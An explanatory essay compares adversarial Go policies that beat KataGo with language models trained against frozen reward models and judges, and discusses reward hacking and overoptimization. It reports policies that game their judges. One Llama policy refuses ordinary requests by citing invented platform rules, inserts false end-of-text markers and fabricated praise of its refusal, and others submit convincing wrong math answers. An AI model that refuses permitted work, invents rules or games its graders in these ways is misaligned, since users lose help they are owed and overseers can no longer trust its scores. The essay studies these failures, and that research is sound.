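# Adversarial game policies and language models trained against reward models: where the comparison holds and where it fails

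## The two training setups and the claim that they are alike

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program trained only to beat one particular opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such programs against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train the language models behind chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will judge better, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. In both procedures, one model learns while another stays fixed, and the learner benefits whenever the fixed model errs in its favour. Several researchers have concluded that a language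 model will exploit its reward model much as the Go attackers exploited KataGo.

Both procedures are forms of reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a number called the reward for them, and becomes more likely to choose the actions that brought higher rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as π(y|x), the probability of taking action y in state x. In Go, the state is the position on the board and the action is a move. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response, which the model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers also call the model itself a "policy".

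### An attacker against a frozen Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo picks its moves with a neural network that has two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to look ahead. The network was trained on games KataGo played against itself. Wang and colleagues built their attacker with most of the same methods, but trained it in games against KataGo instead of against itself.

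The weights of the program under attack, the victim, are frozen, so it does not learn from its losses. The researchers have what they call gray-box access, meaning they can run the victim's network on any position and read the output but cannot see its weights. The attacker's network starts from random weights because copying the victim's would have required access the researchers had ruled out. A random start also encourages the attacker to explore unusual lines of play, whereas a copy might have become only a slightly stronger Go player.

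Training, which they call victim-play, then goes round a loop:

1. The attacker plays games against the frozen victim, using legal moves only.
2. Before each move it searches ahead. In ordinary self-play the search assumes that the opponent thinks like the searcher. Here the search takes the opponent's likely replies from the victim's own network.
3. The rules of Go settle who won.
4. The training algorithm updates the attacker's network, using only positions where it was the attacker's turn, because the aim is to exploit the victim and not to mimic it.
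5. Once the attacker's win rate passes a threshold, the researchers swap in a stronger victim, either a later saved copy from KataGo's training or one that searches deeper.

Without the swaps, the attacker would face full-strength KataGo from the start, lose almost every game and have little to learn from. The victim still does not adapt to the attacker, since each version plays as it would against any other opponent.

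Wang and colleagues look for a circle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. This pattern indicates an exploit, which is behaviour that wins because the victim errs rather than because the play is good. A high win rate alone would not prove that the attacker had found a weakness, since it might have become very good at Go.

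### A language model against a reward model

RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluently. Pretraining on a large body of text has taught it to predict the next token, and fine-tuning on human-written examples has taught it to follow instructions. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from the public dataset PRISM, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the user preferred that answer.

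The reward model turns such choices into scores. It is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the probability is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a score has meaning only relative to other scores. The comparisons constrain the model only on the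 kinds of response that people saw. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the policy moves away from those responses as it trains, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike its own training data.

The loop itself is short. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the frozen reward model scores each finished response, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the higher-scoring responses more probable while limiting the size of each step. Then the next batch begins. If the score were the only target, the policy might learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives it, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

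E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ],

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, and π_ref is a reference model, often the fine-tuned model that training started from. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose that the reference model gave some response one chance in a thousand and the trained policy now gives it every time. The divergence for that prompt is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. With β at 0.1 the policy pays about 0.69 points for the change, and the change is worth making only if the average score rises by more than that. In practice the score usually arrives at the end of the response,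 while the penalty is spread over the tokens.

The penalty limits how far the policy can go in pursuit of a wrong score but does not correct the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" for that reason, and notes that some recent large training runs have done without it. The runs it cites include one whose rewards come from fixed rules rather than a learned model, so they are weak evidence about reward models. But developers also drop the penalty when the scorer is a neural network. In the main experiments of *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge stays fixed while the policy trains, and the reward contains no KL term.

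A judge here is a language model that grades responses in place of a reward model, often using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has two criteria with weights 3 and 1, a response that meets only the first earns 0.75. As with a reward model, the policy benefits from grading errors, because its reward rises whenever the judge marks an unmet criterion as met.

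Both kinds of score are proxies. The proxy reward is the number that training pushes up, and the gold reward is the better standard that it stands in for, which the policy never sees during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a way to measure both. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label pairs of responses, and fitted smaller proxy reward models to those labels. They could then train a policy on a proxy and track both scores during training. They call it overoptimization when the proxy is pushed so far that the true objective suffers. The gold reward rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The gold reward in such an experiment is only a stand-in for human labels, and Gao and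 colleagues note that even real labels can differ from what people actually want.

### Who plays which part

Set side by side, the parts line up as follows.

| Part | Attack on a Go program | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Victim (KataGo) | Reward model or judge |
| Model in training | Attacker (adversarial policy) | Language model (policy) |
| Actions | Legal moves | Tokens |
| Source of the reward | Game result, under the rules | The frozen model's own score |
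| Independent test of success | The same game result | No clear counterpart; true quality stays unobserved |
| People in charge | Researchers who want an exploit | Developers who do not |

The comparison holds well for the top half of the table, except that KataGo makes moves in reply. Its moves shape the game, so an attacker can lead KataGo into a bad position over many turns. A reward model makes no moves and typically returns one number when the response is complete.

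The two setups are less alike in how the result is determined. The rules of Go determine who wins, however high KataGo estimates its own chances to be, whereas in RLHF the frozen reward model's score is itself the result. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states that in RLHF "there is no true reward function", only a proxy for human intent learned from preferences.

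The last row describes ordinary practice, which has exceptions. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a language model, the Hacker, to find exploits in a frozen reward model. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, plus a bonus for evading a second network that learns to recognize exploits. This setup resembles the Go attack, and it differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in its aim of finding exploits and in the bonus added for that purpose.

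### Where the comparison comes from

The idea is older than the Go result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", and noted that the reward function is usually static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) extended the idea to learned rewards. When one neural network is trained to maximize the value that another assigns, training rewards it for finding the other network's errors. The paper compared those errors to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a network fail, and concluded that learned reward functions need the same kind of robustness.

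Neither agenda had an example of a superhuman system failing in this way. FAR AI, a research nonprofit where several of the people behind the KataGo attack worked, had one by March 2023, when it published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The post divides an alignment scheme into a main system, which acts in the world, and helpers, such as reward models, which assist in training or checking it. According to the post, whether the main system will exploit a helper depends on its ability and incentive to do so. Its ability depends on the computation available for the search and on how much it can learn about the helper, which ranges from a rough idea of how the helper works, through gray-box queries, to full access to its weights. The incentive is strongest where the helper supplies the training signal, because exploiting the helper is then part of what training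 rewards.

FAR AI rated the ability medium, the incentive high and the overall risk high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, which includes RLHF. It also rated the ability medium for imitation learning, where a model copies demonstrations, but rated the incentive low and the overall risk low to medium. The difference in risk therefore came from the incentive. The post labels its table of ratings "subjective".

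The post uses KataGo to argue that a helper can keep its weaknesses even when it is very capable. KataGo was far better at Go than any human and was designed to withstand opponents, yet it still had weaknesses. This is good evidence against the general claim that skill brings robustness. It is much weaker evidence that a language model under ordinary training will find a reward model's weak spots, because the Go attacker was built to look for KataGo's. The post answers that the adversary need not be cunning and may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process". It also concedes that results in Go may not carry over to other settings, and that developers who keep training the overseer on fresh human feedback have a chance to correct it.

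A few months earlier, Gao and colleagues had used "adversarial" more narrowly. They observed overoptimization, but reserved the word for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and judged their own models too weak to do that. In their usage, a score can diverge from quality without an attack, whereas in FAR AI's, training itself can be the attacker. The disagreement is partly about the word and partly about how different the exploits are when nothing in the training process is searching for them.

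In July 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues) presented the Go result to a wider audience and drew the same conclusion, that a main system will get a higher rating from a vulnerable helper by exploiting it than by doing the task. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt soon disagreed with Adam Gleave about how much harm this would do in practice. Most of the evidence on the idea is newer than that exchange. The comparison was still in use in 2025, when Wolf and colleagues asked whether repeated rounds of RLHF cure overoptimization or merely postpone an exploitation "akin to persistent adversarial policies".

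How far it holds depends on five differences between the setups, any of which could make exploitation less likely, make it more likely, or only change its form:

1. The rules of Go tell the attacker, independently of KataGo, whether the attack has worked. A reward model's score can rise in the same way for a better response and for an exploit.
2. Wang and colleagues wanted an exploit and designed the training to find one. Developers using RLHF want good responses, and an exploit is a by-product.
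3. The Go attacker could query its victim as often as the computing budget allowed, even in the middle of planning a move. A policy in ordinary RLHF receives scores only for the responses it happens to write, and the human labels that could expose an exploit are expensive.
4. The attacker began with random weights and no habits. A language model begins with a pretrained prior, a distribution over text that makes fluent sentences likely and gibberish very unlikely, and the KL penalty can hold it near that starting point.
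5. KataGo is itself the product, and people go on playing against it. Developers can refit a reward model to new comparisons between rounds and throw it away when training ends, so an exploit matters afterwards only through the habits it leaves in the policy.

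## The shared pattern: a fixed model beaten through its blind spots

Experiments with both setups have produced learners that beat a fixed model while doing the underlying task badly. In Go, the fullest evidence comes from two attacks that Wang and colleagues made on KataGo. For language models, it comes from a 2026 study that trained them against several kinds of judge and then examined what they had learned to write. The Go attacks grew out of earlier work on simulated robots, where the mechanism is easier to see.

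### Robots that win by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method in two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. Each robot observes the position and movement of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The runner had trained by self-play, and an ordinary blocker trained the same way beat it in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

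To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one. Against the ordinary blocker, the runner's losses rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversarial blocker, the blinded runner won 99% of games, so seeing that blocker was what had made it fall. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, which shows that strange behavior alone was not enough. The adversarial blocker's training had found particular positions that the runner's network handled badly.

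The paper also sets out what freezing the victim does to the problem. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action v, which can be written T(s, a, v). If the victim's policy π_v never changes, v is simply a random draw from π_v(·|s), and the attacker faces

T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π_v(·|s).

Because the second player is fixed, it is effectively part of the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the resulting single-player problem. Gleave and colleagues used PPO, which is also common in RLHF. A frozen reward model plays a similar role, though it affects the reward rather than the transitions between states. In both cases, the learner faces a fixed environment that contains another network's mistakes.

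### KataGo passes too early

KataGo is harder to attack than the robots because it looks ahead, using a tree search. The amount of search is measured in visits, each of which is one walk down the tree that normally ends with the network evaluating a new position. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and that with more than 128 visits per move it is stronger than any human.

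The attacker usually searches with 600 visits per move. Whenever the search reaches KataGo's turn, it samples a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network assigns in that position. This predicts KataGo's play almost perfectly when KataGo doesn't search, but underestimates KataGo when it does. A more faithful version runs a full KataGo search for each reply, which multiplies the compute by the size of that search.

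The first attack targeted KataGo without search. The researchers first trained the attacker against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, then moved on to a later version each time the attacker won more than half its games. The finished attacker, called the pass-adversary, won 99.9% of games against the newest network.

The pass-adversary wins by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secures one corner and leaves a few stones scattered through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo passes, the adversary passes, and the computer counts the score. Under the rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory while the adversary's corner counts in full. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After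 its final move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a winning margin of about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

The evidence is against some observers' suspicion that KataGo lost merely because it followed human custom, by which two players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. The researchers had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. Its network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had often played under those rules in training.

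The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. With 2,048 visits each, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. But the patch created a new weakness in positions called seki, where whichever side plays first loses stones, so the correct choice is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up such positions and beat the patched KataGo with them, although it lost to the original.

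### The circular group

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program with a new attacker, the cyclic-adversary. It trained against eleven versions of KataGo without search, from a very early one to the newest, and then against the newest with search increased in steps up to 131,072 visits per move. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at the same setting, so it did not depend on a quirk of the patch.

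In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The cyclic-adversary exploits KataGo by getting it to build a large group that forms a loop, then surrounding and capturing that group.

An expert player on the team analysed one such game. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90%. At move 20, the attacker began a small group in one quarter of the board that any strong player would consider dead. KataGo's stones came to enclose this group, forming the loop. From move 74, the attacker slowly closed in on the loop from outside, over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might have found, but it did not play the move and lost the game.

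David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed that as information about liberties spreads through the network, it may travel around the loop without any sign that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Some evidence fits this explanation. When the researchers changed a stone or two to break the loop in a position, without changing the best move or the real safety of any group, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. In games against the cyclic-adversary, KataGo typically rates its chances of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. These results locate the blind spot well but do not establish that the network counts liberties more than once.

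### Policies that refuse and then praise the refusal

The closest counterpart with language models is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper follows Gao and colleagues in using a strong model to stand in for true quality. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored responses to user requests from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce its scores.

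The smaller judges were either non-reasoning judges, which gave a score immediately, or reasoning judges, which wrote out their thinking first. The reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed similarly well with the gold judge when grading a fixed set of responses. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, and reasoning judges with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 85.9 and 89.3, respectively.

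The researchers then trained three language models as policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge put 70% on a 9 and 30% on an 8, the reward was 8.7. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 requests they had not trained on.

Policies trained on non-reasoning judges showed the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had described. Most eventually earned scores at or near the maximum of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first, then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but every policy's gold score had collapsed by the end. Neither a KL penalty nor detailed rubrics written by the gold judge prevented this collapse.

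With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the outcome looked much better, and by the scores alone it would have counted as a success. The policies again approached the maximum score from their own judge, but this time the gold judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed the same pattern. The policy refused an ordinary request, claiming that a platform rule forbade it. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, followed by what looked like an outside assessment praising the refusal. Finally, it made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave such outputs high scores.

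The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system. The judge was GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing. Among the models on the benchmark's published list, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher (92.4%), and DeepSeek-R1 was just below the policy (89.2%). The policy scored 39.1% on the harder technical prompts.

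A second version of the experiment used a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring one. The policy wrote eight responses to each request, and each response's reward was the share of the other seven it beat. The Llama policy trained this way scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It did produce an answer, but surrounded it with false end-of-text markers, praise for itself, and requirements that the user had never stated but its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's and to mark the competing answer down for missing them.

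The result has two limits. First, the effect was strongest in the Llama policy. Liu and colleagues report that the policies trained from the two Qwen models did not perform at the same level, which they attribute to the different starting model. Second, the gold standard was itself a language model. When a policy fools it, the experiment's measure of quality fails along with the judge used in training, and the researchers found out what had happened only by reading the outputs.

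School mathematics avoids the second limit because the correct answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small policies on word problems against frozen judges that were given each solution but not the correct answer. With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters and a judge of 1.5 billion, the judge accepted 68% of the policy's answers to unseen problems at the start and nearly 100% after 150 training steps. Over the same steps, the share of answers that were correct fell from 33% to 9%.

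The judge's reward was not always to blame for a lack of progress. In a control run that used the same recipe but rewarded correct answers directly, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by about 5 percentage points, whereas no judge produced a detectable gain. The policy with half a billion parameters showed no detectable gain even in the control run, so its failure to improve with a judge is weak evidence against the judges. Its fall to 9% accuracy is stronger evidence, because its accuracy stayed near its starting level when correct answers were rewarded.

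### How narrow the exploits are

The cyclic-adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it manages to build a loop. It is also weak against people. A member of Wang and colleagues' team who was new to Go beat both attackers, and a public bot running the cyclic-adversary played more than 2,300 games on a Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The bot's search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its human opponents', which may have weakened it, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed much.

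The refusing Llama policy is a good match for the cyclic-adversary. It is useless to someone who wants an essay, just as the cyclic-adversary is little help to someone learning Go, and nearly all of the measured success in both cases comes from one trick. Both tricks also took time to develop. Midway through training, the Go attacker was capturing large groups with few liberties, often not circular ones, and this almost never worked against a KataGo with 4,096 visits. Later it captured mostly circular groups, and only near the end did it win consistently against search. The Llama policy's gold score likewise stayed fairly flat for hundreds of steps before it jumped. An evaluation halfway through either run would have missed the exploit responsible for most of the policy's final success.

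In both cases, training found an exploit that the first patch didn't stop. The ban on early passes stopped the pass-adversary completely, but a new round of training found the circular group. In preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues had seen policies write text designed to win high scores, so they instructed the judges to treat such text as very poor quality and clearly marked where each response began and ended. Training still found the refusal strategy. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target that strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it. The Go patch was more effective, probably because a few lines of code can rule out a pass entirely, while a written instruction depends on the same judge to recognize the text it describes.

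The mathematics results fit the comparison less well. The wrong answers that Haosen Wang's judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it. The judge accepts some plausible errors from the beginning, and training makes such errors more common without producing a trick that is easy to describe, as the Go exploits are. The two exploits against KataGo also required play that it would almost never meet from a normal opponent, whereas a policy can exploit a judge with text that looks ordinary.

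### From one victim to another

An exploit that works only on the model it was trained against would be a smaller problem, because a second model could catch it. In Go, the evidence on whether exploits transfer to other models is mixed. Without further training, the cyclic-adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are far below its win rate against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Transfer can also fail between versions of the same program. By the end of its training, the pass-adversary won only about 22% of games against the earlier version of KataGo it had first trained against.

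People used the exploit against other programs much more successfully than the attacker did. An expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the game records and learned to build and capture loops without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot run by someone else on a public server, and beat it even after giving it nine free moves at the start. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Many programs therefore shared the blind spot. The attacker had low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because its search predicted KataGo's moves whoever the opponent was, so it repeatedly mispredicted theirs.

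One possible explanation for why separately built Go programs share a blind spot was the convolutional network, which KataGo uses and which processes the board through small overlapping patches. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this idea by training a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a quite different architecture, and cyclic attacks beat that program too. The paper suggests self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never need to judge a loop correctly.

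The refusal strategy transferred between judges without human help. It worked against a 4-billion-parameter judge, then a gold judge thirty times as large, and then GPT-4.1, with a different grading format and different requests. The small judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, so it may have picked up the gold judge's errors along with its standards, which would partly explain the first transfer. One of the study's tests supports this. When reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's scores alone, the policies trained against them showed the usual pattern of a high training score and a low gold score. Inherited reasoning cannot fully explain the success against GPT-4.1, which was not involved in training the judges. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, so they may share weaknesses.

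Exploits also transfer between models from different companies. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained policies from the Qwen3 family on mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and suppressing the policies' reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 14 billion parameters. A strict panel of three judges from different families still accepted 55% of them, and training directly against the panel did not remove the problem.

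On this evidence, exploits of language-model judges transfer more readily than the Go attacker did. This may be because a language policy does not have to predict its judge while it writes. It learns a way of responding and uses it on any judge, much as the human expert used the loop. It may also be because the errors Zhou found are convincing wrong answers, and any judge that relies on how plausible a solution looks is vulnerable to them. Neither explanation has been tested directly against the Go case. Because the exploits transfer, agreement between several judges gives developers weaker evidence of quality than it appears to.

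### More computation for the victim

A natural response is to let the victim search for longer, which for KataGo means more visits per move. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the unpatched program while keeping the attacker at 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic-adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
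| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search clearly helps, since the fall from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance. The last two figures come from 50 games each, and the 72% is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 58% and 84%, so these figures alone do not show that the decline continues. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The researchers also took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win, and let it search longer. At 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight. But the attacker in those games had trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits. The later attacker, trained against much deeper search, set traps that took more moves to complete. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came about 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake on average, compared with 6.4 for the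 earlier attacker against weaker search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, KataGo still missed the right move at 1 billion visits.

Reasoning before giving a score is a judge's counterpart to search. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge on the gold judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with the gold judge |
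|---|---|---|
| Low | 43.2 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200.3 | 86.0 |
| High | 981.6 | 89.3 |

Policies trained on the low-effort judge reached high training scores soonest, and their gold scores fell the most. Policies trained on the medium-effort judge got better gold scores, and those trained on the high-effort judge got the best. But the best gold scores are the least trustworthy, because the policies that the researchers examined had earned them by fooling the gold judge. Longer reasoning seems to have blocked the easy exploits and left one that also worked on stronger judges. In Go, a more elaborate form of the attack also survived the extra computation, but deeper search lowered the attacker's win rate, whereas the policies went on to earn nearly full marks from the reasoning judges.

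Search and written reasoning also differ in principle. KataGo's search plays out real continuations under the rules of Go, so with unlimited time it would reach the correct answer in any position. A judge that writes more reasoning is running the same network again, with no guarantee that the extra text will correct a mistaken premise. When the gold judge graded one of the refusals, it started from the invented rule and reasoned sensibly to a score of 9.

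Other work casts doubt on whether judge reasoning reliably helps, even by a gold judge's standard. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reasoning judges with answer-only judges on creative writing, using a learned gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate on static tests, but the answer-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the gap may not come from reasoning itself, and a smaller follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but under a gold judge that their policies had learned to deceive. Neither study settles whether reasoning helps, but in both, accuracy on a fixed set of responses was a poor guide to how well a judge held up once a policy trained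 against it.

Using a larger judge helps more dependably, at least within one family of models. In Haosen Wang's experiments with the half-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5 judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up accepting 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter judge did much better than the other two, but it had accepted only 16% before training began. Size predicted performance poorly across families. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 76% of wrong answers, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%.

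## The missing win signal: who decides that the attack succeeded

The Go attacker earns its reward under the rules of the game, while a language model in RLHF earns its reward from the reward model's own output. Any error in the reward model becomes an equal error in the reward, so an exploit takes less work than in Go and is harder for developers to notice. But the language model's early gains in reward are usually real improvements, a benefit the Go attack lacks because each of its wins is only a loss for KataGo.

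### Quality plus error

One can split the score that a reward model gives to response y into two parts:

r(x, y) = g(x, y) + e(x, y).

Here g is the gold reward and e is the reward model's error. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues treat g as a hidden quantity that developers can only infer from people's comparisons.

Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's true quality, g, plus the model's error, e. A policy's usual answer to some prompt scores 2, and two other answers it writes both score 3. One is a better answer, with g a point higher and e unchanged. The other is a worse answer in a more confident tone, with g a point lower and e two points higher. The training algorithm receives a 3 in both cases and makes both answers more probable. The training curve shows only the average score over many prompts, not how much of it comes from g or e. If e is easier to raise than g,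 most of the increase will be error, but the curve will look the same as if the answers had improved.

In the Go attack, KataGo's errors affect the attacker's reward only by changing the moves KataGo plays. The search evaluates positions with the attacker's own network, not KataGo's, and uses the actual result whenever a line of play reaches the end of the game. The attacker's network also makes mistakes, but learning from the results of finished games keeps correcting it, whereas the reward model is not corrected during a round of RLHF.

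### If KataGo's own estimate were the reward

A thought experiment, not an experimental result, shows how much the source of the reward matters. Suppose Wang and colleagues had changed only the reward in their attack, giving the attacker KataGo's own estimate of the attacker's chance of winning.

During most of the cyclic attack, KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99%. If the attacker had been rewarded after every move with KataGo's estimate of the attacker's chances, it would have earned less than 0.01 for most of its moves, while an attacker that kept the game even would have earned about 0.5 per move. Training would have steered the attacker away from the cyclic attack and towards positions that KataGo rated as good for the attacker.

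The outcome depends partly on when the attacker receives the estimate. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often drops sharply one move before the capture, so an attacker that received only the last estimate of the game could still get a high reward from the cyclic attack. This setup is closer to RLHF, where the score usually comes at the end of a response. Even then, the pass-adversary would get a reward of less than 0.005, because KataGo's network still estimated a high chance of winning after its final move.

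An attacker with this reward might still exploit KataGo, but by getting it to overrate the attacker's groups instead of its own. If David Wu's explanation is right and the network overrates the safety of groups that form a loop, the attacker could build loops from its own stones and leave them undefended. KataGo would rate the attacker's position highly, and the attacker would be rewarded whether or not it could win from there.

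The Go attacker benefits when KataGo underrates the attacker's position, whereas a language model does when the reward model overrates its response. If a reward model underrates good answers, training moves the policy away from them, which damages the policy but gives it nothing to exploit.

The missing win signal also makes exploitation more likely in one respect, because an error by the reward model is enough by itself. In Go, the attacker benefits from KataGo's misjudgment only after turning it into captured stones, which takes more than 100 moves of preparation in the cyclic attack. A language model's exploit succeeds as soon as the reward model gives the response a high score.

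### Disputed wins in Go

The win signal in Go was open to dispute. Human players customarily remove dead stones before counting, and if they can't agree on which stones are dead, they play on or ask a referee. Under that custom, KataGo would almost certainly have won the games it lost to the pass-adversary, so one could argue that the attacker exploited the choice of rules rather than KataGo.

However, KataGo had trained under the same computer rules, and no other set of rules was more common in its training data. Its creator told Wang and colleagues that these rules made up a few percent of that data, or as much as 10% to 20% counting variants whose differences do not matter here.

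The objection shows that people choose the standard of success in Go too, and that the same finished board can have different winners under different scoring rules. It does not apply to the cyclic attack, because captured stones leave the board and the loss counts under any scoring method. The researchers also checked that the cyclic-adversary was not winning by the passing trick. The dispute is only about which of two known procedures to apply, and a third party could carry out either without asking KataGo who won. No comparable procedure exists for deciding which of two essays is better.

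### Why early gains are usually real

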